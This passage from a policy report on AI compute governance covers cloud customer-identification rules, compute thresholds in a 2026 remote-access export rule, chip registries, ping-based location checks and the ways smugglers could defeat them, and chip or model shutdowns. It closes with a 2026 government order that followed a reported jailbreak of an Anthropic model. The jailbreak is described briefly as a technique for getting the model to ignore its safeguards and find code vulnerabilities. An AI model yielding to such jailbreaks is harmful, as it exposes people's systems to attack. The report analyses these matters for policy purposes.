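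The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and send it to the bureau. The procedures must keep out military and intelligence users, weapons programmes and blacklisted companies, including those that would only use the chips remotely. The exporter must also list every intended remote user located in, or belonging to a company based in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. A buyer that rents out the chips must agree not to transfer models trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless the bureau allows it.

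The rule sets no minimum rental for inclusion on the list, so read literally, it requires a Chinese cloud company to name a student who rents one chip for an afternoon as well as a laboratory that rents ten thousand. It also does not specify what details the list must contain, how long the bureau may keep it, or whether anyone must tell the people on it. The SCA objection probably does not apply here, because the chip exporter, not a cloud company that serves the people named, sends the list to the government.

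In the rule's defence, it affects few transactions. The bureau expected about 100 extra applications a year, and an exporter who dislikes the terms can decline to apply. But the remote users have no say. The 2024 draft had been open to public comment for three months, whereas export-control law allowed the bureau to skip the comment period for this rule, which took effect on the day of publication. Since then, the Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026), has required data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to check who owns their customers. Identification duties therefore appear in licence conditions as well as in the general rules.

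### Choices for a drafter

Whether to check every customer or only large ones depends on the problem. A rule limited to large customers would miss nearly all hackers, who can make do with a server that costs a few dollars a month. Training one of the most advanced models costs many millions, so a rule aimed at that training doesn't need to cover small customers. The 2024 draft addressed both problems in one text and applied its identity checks to small customers as well as large ones. Two separate rules would be easier to defend, one to identify the few customers who rent enormous clusters and one to make providers act on accounts that show signs of abuse. Looking for abuse means monitoring how customers behave, which is uncomfortable for dissidents too, but it doesn't require every customer to show identification first.

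The banking history and the SCA both support requiring providers to keep records, which officials have to request, rather than file reports. But officials can't subpoena the records of a training run they have never heard of, which is a serious gap for a government worried about secret runs. As a compromise, providers could report the size and dates of a large run but not the customer's name, which officials would need legal process to learn. Such a report would probably be easier to defend under the SCA, which protects information about customers, although so few organisations can afford a run of that size that the name might be easy to guess.

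The hardest choice is how long to keep the data. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted providers to keep records for two years after an account closes, because an investigator may not hear of an intrusion until months after the closure. Deleting records earlier protects customers from thieves and from a later government with different interests. Setting a separate period for each kind of record would resolve much of this conflict. The 2024 draft already accepts a description of an identity document in place of a copy, so a rule could forbid copies and lose little. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted providers to destroy Americans' documents promptly after the check, while the bureau had only asked whether to require deletion. Login histories reveal the most about a person's movements, and a rule could count the two years from each login instead of from the end of the account.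 When the newspaper closed its account after renting its server for ten years, the provider would then hold only the last two years of logins.

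## Setting a compute threshold and seeing whether it holds

A compute threshold imposes a duty only on those who use more than a stated amount of computing. The assurance that monitoring would leave nearly all computing unaffected depends on how high that amount is. The newest American threshold is far below the size of a giant training cluster.

### What the number can count

Rules aimed at the most capable AI models usually identify them by the number of operations (FLOP) used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the threshold at 10²⁶. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, so the total is a rough guide to danger. But outsiders can't easily measure it during training, and companies can dispute what counts toward it. California's SB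 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, settles one such dispute by including later fine-tuning.

A regulator can instead count the chips in a cluster or measure their combined speed. Biden's order also covered clusters in a single data centre that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Inspectors can check a cluster before anyone trains a model on it, but the number of chips alone doesn't show whether it will be used for climate research or to train a chatbot.

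Export officials count the processing power that a company ships or rents out, in units of total processing performance (TPP). They can add it up by customer, data centre or country. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gave many countries a fixed allocation, and the bureau explained in guidance that chips approved under a licence would count against it. The government never enforced the framework.

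TPP measures speed, while a training threshold measures total work. Converting one into the other requires assuming how long the customer keeps the chips and how heavily it uses them.

### The rule of November 2026

The bureau took the position in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that route.

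Suppliers now need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these places, and it applies to data centres anywhere in the world. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Cuba, Iran and Sudan, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The bureau decides applications case by case.

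Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing chips between buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster explains that the term covers separate sites that operate as one, because their network connections let them pool computing power, spread work between them and copy each other's data. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre in Jakarta that imports chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese laboratory may need a licence for the change. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

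The public can comment for 60 days, until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force. Johnson notes that its "interim final" status let the Commerce Department skip the usual notice and comment. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

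The case for the rule is serious. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that in 2027 American installed compute would be 12 times what Chinese firms can use, instead of six times, if the government enforced controls on remote access and smuggling and withdrew licences for Nvidia's H200 chip.

The rule still works through shipments of chips, so it leaves a gap in the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can lawfully build data centres there and use them from abroad. It lists the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, among pending legislation. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that the department could directly control a foreign person's remote access to a chip, wherever the chip is. The House text ties this power to serious risks to national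 security or foreign policy, but leaves any compute threshold to the department. The bill would therefore give controls on remote access a firmer legal basis, but would not guarantee small customers an exemption.

### Who is above 12 million TPP

The size of the threshold is easiest to judge in H100s, which are no longer Nvidia's newest chips but remain a common yardstick.

1. An H100 performs about 989 trillion dense operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800.
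2. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 chips.
3. At full speed, 760 chips perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Training usually achieves much less than full speed, and at 40 percent utilisation the figure is about 3 × 10¹⁷.
4. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the chips perform roughly 8 × 10²³ operations in a month.
5. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 125 months, or a little over ten years.

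Training with 8-bit numbers could halve the time to about five years, but nobody would spend that long on one training run. So the line is far below what a company needs to train a model at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order.

The threshold is, however, about the right size for a serious AI company with a smaller budget. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported that fully training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At that rate, 760 chips would need five months. DeepSeek also disclosed that its worldwide chatbot and programming service ran on an average of about 1,800 chips during one day in early 2025, so a service less than half that size would exceed the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the rule with "training or running" advanced models in mind, and the threshold is better suited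 to running them.

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 760 chips cost about $1.1 million a month. A student, a newspaper or a small opposition party would not rent that much. The typical customer above the threshold is a company that trains mid-sized models or serves one to many people. With newer hardware, such a company needs little floor space. Each processor in Nvidia's GB200 racks has a TPP of about 40,000, so four racks of 72 processors stay just below the threshold and a fifth crosses it.

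A low threshold also makes evasion harder. A Chinese laboratory that wanted 100,000 H100s without triggering the rule would have to spread them across more than 130 unconnected data centres, which would be slow and very conspicuous.

The word "aggregate" could still affect small customers. The bureau's explanation refers to compute supplied to "an entity" in one sentence and to "companies" in another. If an operator counts all its Chinese customers together, 76 firms with ten chips each would reach the threshold, and the operator would need to know who owns each one. Commenters should ask the bureau to count each customer separately, along with any companies under the same control.

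Providers may also stay well below the legal limit to be safe. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia told customers they could be sued for serving Chinese clients. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have put related loans on hold. Some of those tenants probably exceed the threshold. But if operators decide that Chinese customers are not worth the trouble, a firm that rents 20 chips will lose its supplier too.

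### Why regulators want lower thresholds

The pressure to lower a fixed threshold depends partly on how quickly a given capability gets cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That figure is for using models, and training has become cheaper more slowly. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, a result that took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ after a little over two years.

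Gains from algorithmic progress may be smaller for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most past improvement depended on training at large scale, and that small models improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If that is right, regulators have less reason to extend monitoring to small clusters.

Developers can also train a model across several sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. By a standard estimate the run took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶, so it does not prove that anyone could hide a frontier run this way. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides the work to stay under a reporting threshold, much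 as some bank customers split their deposits. A regulator can respond by adding up the compute used across sites, as the November rule does, or by lowering the threshold for each site.

Heavy use of compute after training also weakens training thresholds. Some models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, so a company can improve results without a larger training run. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that a rapid shift towards using compute this way could derail governance based on training compute. Capacity thresholds are less affected because they count chips regardless of their task, but this means they also cover companies that only run models.

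Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download it, and neither kind of threshold can control its use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as an H100. To control what people do with such a model, a government would have to monitor individual machines. That would be oppressive and would not work, so a regulator would do better to give up that aim than to lower the threshold.

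Some people who consider advanced AI a threat to human survival openly accept very low thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) suggests a limit of eight of the best chips of 2024. Such low limits are consistent with the fears behind them, since a ban meant to last for decades has to account for improvements in algorithms. But many university departments and hospitals could own 16 H100s, so monitoring would extend beyond a few giant companies.

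### Can thresholds rise with the frontier?

Defenders of thresholds reply that governments can keep exempting nearly everyone by raising the thresholds as the largest training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) supports them. It forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, but that a rule covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch about 14 to 16 new ones a year.

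A rising compute threshold suits a government that wants to monitor the most advanced models. If the government is worried about a particular capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, a rising threshold would exempt models with that capability from monitoring just as more people could afford to train them. Drafters need to decide which problem they are addressing before they promise that the threshold will rise.

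American export controls on computers are a long-running test of a compute threshold. In 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the government before they sent computers above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to about 50 countries, including China and Russia. Two years later Apple's Power Mac G4, an ordinary desktop computer, exceeded the threshold. President Clinton had already announced an increase, but the law required a six-month wait before it took effect. By early 2002 President Bush had raised the threshold to 190,000 million, 95 times the original.

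Thresholds can rise quickly, as the computer limit did, but the cash threshold in banking stayed the same for half a century. The most likely explanation is that the computer limit reduced American manufacturers' sales, which gave them a strong reason to fight it. A rule that only makes providers identify or report their customers costs them much less, and the customers may not know enough to complain. I expect steady pressure to raise limits on chip sales and very little to raise reporting thresholds.

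The US has both tightened and loosened its chip controls since 2022. The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then sold versions with slower connections in China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection-speed test, which brought those versions under control. The January 2026 policy loosened controls on chips like the H200.

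Compute thresholds proposed or adopted since 2023 vary enormously:

| Measure | What the threshold covers | Level | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | One cluster in a single data centre | 10²⁰ operations a second | 100,000 |
| AI Diffusion framework, January 2025 | Large shipments to close allies | 253,000,000 TPP | 16,000 |
| The same framework | One buyer's yearly purchases without a licence in many other countries | 26,900,000 TPP | 1,700 |
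| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Compute supplied to companies from listed countries | 12,000,000 TPP | 760 |
| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Any cluster | 16 H100s | 16 |

The figure for large shipments comes from the law firm Hogan Lovells, which explains that the bureau had to receive the buyer's written commitments before such a shipment left. The table shows that a promise to monitor only "large" clusters means little unless it defines "large" with a number. It does not show officials lowering one threshold step by step, because its numbers serve different purposes.

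American rules already include a limit that adjusts automatically. Under the January 2026 licensing policy (Federal Register, 2026), an exporter's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. A monitoring threshold could similarly be tied to the size of the largest known clusters, with a minimum that officials cannot lower on their own.

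### How drift would show

Changes in how officials add up compute deserve as much attention as changes in the threshold itself. Biden's order counted machines in a single data centre, while the November rule counts linked ones. The next step might be to add up what one customer rents from several unrelated providers. That would stop a developer from dividing a large run between them, but the providers would have to share customer records with one another or with the government. A threshold meant to limit monitoring would then require a central database of customers, including small ones.

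Officials can also lower a threshold by regulation alone. The November rule reversed much of a 17-year-old position without a new act of Congress. It also lets the Commerce Secretary, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, add to the five countries for which chip shipments now need licences. Putting the number in statute would make it harder to lower, but it can also delay an increase, as the Power Mac episode shows.

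A demand to know what customers run is the clearest warning. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to suggest products and posts. The exemption spares a lot of ordinary business, but an operator cannot apply it by counting chips, because someone has to establish what the chips are doing. A signed statement from the customer would reveal little, automated analysis of power use and network traffic would reveal more, and an inspection of the customer's files could reveal everything. Drafters who want such an exemption should let operators rely on the signed statement unless they have specific evidence that it is false, and should forbid them to open customers' files to check it.

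## Tracking chips with registries and location checks

A limit measured in chips works only if officials know where the chips are, and smuggled chips go uncounted. A chip registry records where each chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is there.

### What a registry would record

As IAPS describes it, a registry might hold a unique identifier for each chip, such as its serial number, along with the company that bought it and the country or site where it is used. The manufacturer would create the entry when the chip leaves the factory. If the seller and the buyer both had to report each later sale, a report from only one would reveal a gap in the records.

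Resale and scrapping are the hardest stages to record. Without physical checks, a registry would mostly record what honest owners do. An owner could report a chip as destroyed and then sell it to a smuggler, unless owners had to submit proof, such as a certified recycler's receipt with the serial number. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes an IAPS researcher who says that smugglers usually re-export chips through a shell company or distributor in a third country, such as Malaysia, and that the shell companies then disappear.

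Mobile networks already use a similar register. Every phone has a unique device number, and a network can refuse to connect phones listed as stolen. Turkey and Pakistan also use phone registers for a new purpose, blocking handsets whose owners have not paid import charges. A chip registry could not block chips by itself, because an AI chip can work without joining a public network.

### How a ping-based check works

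A ping-based check uses cryptography to establish which chip is answering and timing to limit how far away it can be.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and publishes a matching key, which can confirm the chip's signatures but cannot create them.
2. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
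4. The server stops the clock and uses the published key to check that the right chip signed the right number.

The number has to be new each time. Otherwise, a computer near the server could replay an old answer.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round trip allows about 100 kilometres between the server and the chip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip is within a circle of about 600 kilometres around the server. It could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, but not in Guangzhou, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply over fibre from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Checks from servers in other known locations produce more circles, and the chip must be where they all overlap.

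A smuggler with a radio link could send signals faster than fibre can carry them. The verifier can account for this by using the full speed of light, which widens the circle in the example to 900 kilometres. No signal can travel faster than that, but the wider circle makes it harder for an honest owner to prove that a chip is outside a banned country. After trials with real ping times, IAPS guessed that honest owners might fail to prove this in more than half of cases, although better calibration could reduce the failures.

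Estimates of accuracy vary with the method and the number of landmarks. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 kilometres. CSET puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test in which timing ruled out nine of 11 false data-centre locations around the world and accepted the true one. One of the 169 public measuring points that replied had the wrong location on file and produced a physically impossible result. The researchers' method discarded that result, but a similar error might cause a system with few landmarks to wrongly flag an honest owner.

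### Relays and stolen keys

A smuggler could place a computer in Kuala Lumpur that forwards each random number to a chip in Guangzhou and returns the signed reply. The computer has no key to sign the reply itself, so the signal still has to travel to Guangzhou and back. Dorsey (2026) explains in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, that attackers can therefore add delay but not remove it. However, a slow reply doesn't prove smuggling, because network congestion can also delay replies.

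The argument fails if the verifier estimates distance from normal internet delays instead of the physical limit. IAPS warns that a smuggler with private fibre could then reply faster than expected and make the chip appear closer than it is.

A stolen key would defeat the check. A smuggler could copy it to an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would sign every challenge on time while the chip ran in China. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying chips by measurable features of the hardware instead, and their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. If each chip has its own key, a smuggler has to extract thousands of keys to hide a large cluster. But if the manufacturer keeps copies, a single breach could expose them all.

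### What the check reveals

Each check shows the chip's identity, its rough location and that it was switched on. The landmark may also receive an internet address that points to the data-centre operator. Repeated checks create a record of when the chip was running, and hourly checks would add 8,760 entries per chip each year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security could instead periodically ask exporters or users for a check, which would reveal much less about when the chip was running.

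The location check does not show what the chip is computing or who is using it. That protects users but also leaves a serious gap in enforcement. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes mandatory tracking, points out that a chip in Singapore could belong to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is about who uses chips abroad, so officials will also need customer records to enforce it.

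Combining location logs with cloud companies' customer registers could let officials see who is using the chips. Suppose a newspaper rents a rack of AI chips in Kuala Lumpur to search a large leak of documents. From the location log alone, an official could learn only that some chips there were busy for three weeks. With the cloud company's customer register, the official could also learn that the newspaper was renting them, and perhaps guess when it would publish.

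Nvidia is already collecting both kinds of information. Its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, started as a way for cloud companies to manage their chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Nvidia then reportedly made joining a monitoring programme a condition of official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out its chips) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that the bureau's audits use its records. Nvidia has not said whether the bureau will receive data outside those audits.

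Nvidia also requires neoclouds to hand over customer lists before it allocates chips, according to a report in The Information summarised in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia has not announced a plan to combine these lists with location data, but a chip-tracking law that limits only what the government collects would leave it free to do so.

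### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text, in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), required location verification on advanced chips before export but did not specify a method. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the revised text at length.

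| Provision | Text of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First security mechanisms | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| When the bureau gets a report | A licence holder has credible information that someone diverted or tampered with a chip | A mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a banned destination, after time for checks or repairs |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
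| Power to require those mechanisms | The department must, if it finds them appropriate | The department may |
| Record of every chip's location and end user | Optional | Optional |

The revised bill accepts several methods besides pings, including on-site counts by auditors and, for companies with US headquarters, certification that they keep the chips under secure control. An annual count reveals far less than an hourly ping, so it matters who chooses the method. Dorsey writes that companies do, while Rehman, who supports the bill but has no legal training, thinks the Commerce Department does. Drafters could settle this by giving owners an explicit right to choose audits. Rehman objects that owners who know the date of an audit can move chips beforehand. Owners who choose audits should therefore have to accept surprise visits.

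Under the committee text's new reporting duty, companies would have to notify the government even if a check merely stayed inconclusive. This undercuts an assurance from one of the supporters, the CAIS Action Fund, which is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. It says companies would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, which is true only of the 2025 text. If around half of the checks on honest owners failed, the bureau would receive many reports about innocent people, as FinCEN does from banks.

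Under the 2025 text, the department could have imposed kill switches without another vote in Congress. The text required it to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, as well as ways to verify their workloads. The department then had to require any mechanism it found appropriate, which could serve any national security or foreign policy objective it chose.

The later clause that the CAIS Action Fund quotes covers kill switches, geofencing (which disables a chip outside an approved area) and any other mechanism that may "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. The clause might still allow workload monitoring, because software can observe what a chip does without hindering it. A drafter who wants to exclude such monitoring should name it too.

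In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the act and two other chip measures into the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act would very likely become law if it were included.

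House Republicans published a text on 8 December, before Congress had passed the bill. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, describes the bill's limits on chip sales to China but does not mention location checks. Anyone drafting with reference to the act should check the enacted wording, since the clauses on reports and kill switches have already changed once.

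### The dispute over tracking

Supporters argue that tracking would let the United States sell more chips abroad. If officials can tell which chips have gone missing, they have less reason to restrict sales to a whole country. An American server company with customers in Malaysia said it would gladly adopt Nvidia's tool if that helped its customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). This is a real benefit, but buyers who need approval can't easily refuse to be tracked.

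The CAIS Action Fund adds that chip operators already collect more revealing data, such as power use and temperature. That is true, but an operator watching its own machines has much less power over a customer than a government does.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The claim of infeasibility now looks weak. Researchers had already demonstrated a basic version on Nvidia's H100. Newsroom America reported that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do it, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Two and a half weeks after that report, Nvidia announced its own requirement. Older chips may still be a problem, because Nvidia reportedly supports the signed reports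 behind Fleet Intelligence only on its two newest chip families.

Cost is not much of an obstacle either. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The low price also makes it easy to extend tracking to more chips.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law raises a stronger objection about security. Manufacturers sell the same chips at home and abroad, so an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking software could locate chips in American military or government systems. The group also fears that attackers could use the mechanism to disable chips. That danger is much greater for a remote switch than for software that only signs random numbers, but any software that answers messages from outside can have bugs.

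Critics often cite the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt voice and data. It included a "Law Enforcement Access Field" so that the government could decrypt the messages. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption but lock the government out. The field had a 16-bit checksum, so a user could forge a valid one by trying at most 65,536 values. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law wrongly describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

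The comparison between location checks and the Clipper chip is weak on privacy, because Clipper exposed what people said and a location ping does not. It is stronger on effectiveness, because Clipper failed against the people it was meant to catch, and a smuggler with a stolen key could likewise defeat location checks while honest owners kept reporting where their chips were.

Chinese officials see tracking as a threat from the American government. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and Transformer notes that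 timing checks don't need one. Still, Chinese buyers had some reason to worry about future chips, because the bill then before Congress ordered a study of ways to modify them after sale.

### Clauses to check in a tracking law

Whoever runs the landmark servers sees every check, whether it succeeds or fails. A law that limits reports to suspicious cases therefore offers little protection if a ministry runs the servers. CSET's proposal for a certified third party would help if the law also stopped officials from demanding the logs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more private design for future chips, in which the device would measure its own distance from the landmarks and prove that it was in a permitted area without revealing where.

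The optional record in the Chip Security Act would let the department store the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, including chips that nobody suspects. Rehman wants to make the record compulsory, partly because it could later help verify an international AI treaty. That purpose may be worthwhile, but Congress has debated a different one. A narrower law could give officials records of only those failed location checks that remain unexplained after a set period, and require the server operator to delete records of successful checks within a month.

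The scope of the law may depend on definitions that officials can change. The 2025 text applies only to chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries, so extending it to chips in the United States would need another law. But it identifies the chips by their export-control classification and includes any successor or "substantially similar" category. The bureau sets those categories by regulation and could add weaker chips without a vote in Congress. Some consumer hardware is already near or above the export-control threshold. In October 2023 Nvidia disclosed that new export controls covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. Including gaming cards would add individuals to a registry that would otherwise name mostly companies. Congress could prevent this by limiting the law to data-centre chips and writing a minimum performance level into the statute.

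Foster, one of the sponsors, intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check before the chip could connect.

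## Switching off chips, accounts and models

Foster proposes a licence to operate a chip, which would let the government stop the chip as well as locate it. Closing an account or withdrawing a model needs no new hardware. In June 2026 the US government made one company withdraw two models within hours.

### How each switch works

A chip that needs a licence would work like software on subscription. The manufacturer builds in a key for checking signatures. Whoever issues licences signs a short message that names the chip and sets a limit, such as 30 days or a number of operations. The chip checks the signature, counts down, and stops or slows at the limit unless it has a new licence. The owner could load the licence from a memory stick, so the chip would never need to go online.

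Letting a licence expire is a slow way to switch off a chip, because a chip with a fresh 30-day licence keeps running for 30 days whatever the government decides. Shorter licences would speed this up, but a fault at the issuing office could then stop every honest owner's chips. An official who dislikes an owner can also stop their chips without ordering a shutdown, by not processing the renewal application, and the owner then has no decision to challenge. Drafters can reduce that danger by making licences renew automatically unless the office refuses in writing.

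A cloud or AI company can close an account in minutes by rejecting the customer's password and access keys. Because it can cut off a single newspaper without affecting other customers, few people notice.

A company can withdraw a model from every user by stopping its servers from answering requests for it, but this works only while the company runs the model itself. For example, Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once it is installed on the Pentagon's systems, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

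| Cut-off | How fast | Who loses service | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licence not renewed | When the current licence runs out | Everyone who uses that chip | Chips that need no licence |
| Account closed | Minutes | One customer | Other providers, downloaded models |
| Hosted model withdrawn | Hours | Every user of that model | Copies that others already run |

### The order of 12 June 2026

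Anthropic offered two versions of its most capable model that month. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had the same underlying abilities but fewer safeguards, went to selected organisations. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, the company received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such letters impose an export licence requirement on one company immediately, without public rulemaking. This one required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model, even inside the United States.

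The Commerce Department had often used these letters to stop American companies from selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

Anthropic shut down both models for everyone that evening. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company could not block only foreigners at short notice. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, and a payment card shows where the bank is, but neither reveals citizenship. A chatbot company cannot use them to tell a Canadian nurse working in Ohio from an American one. Because any breach carried penalties, the only safe course was to cut off Americans as well as foreigners.

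### Two accounts of the danger

The order followed a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, a researcher at Amazon found the jailbreak and the company's chief executive told the government about it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so Amazon had little obvious reason to invent a problem.

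David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and wrote that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. By his account, the government sent the export letter reluctantly, as a last resort. An administration official gave Axios' *Scoop* a different reason, saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few weeks. Anthropic could not have met that condition by fixing the model.

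Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration that the company reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Outside testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, without finding one. The company also suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

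Both accounts may be partly true. A technique that finds only minor flaws in one program might find serious ones in another, and a government responsible for thousands of old computer systems has reason to worry about that before it has proof. But Anthropic was right to warn that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Officials can use a test that no model can pass to block any model they choose.

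### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic could use it too. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable stayed off until the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter.

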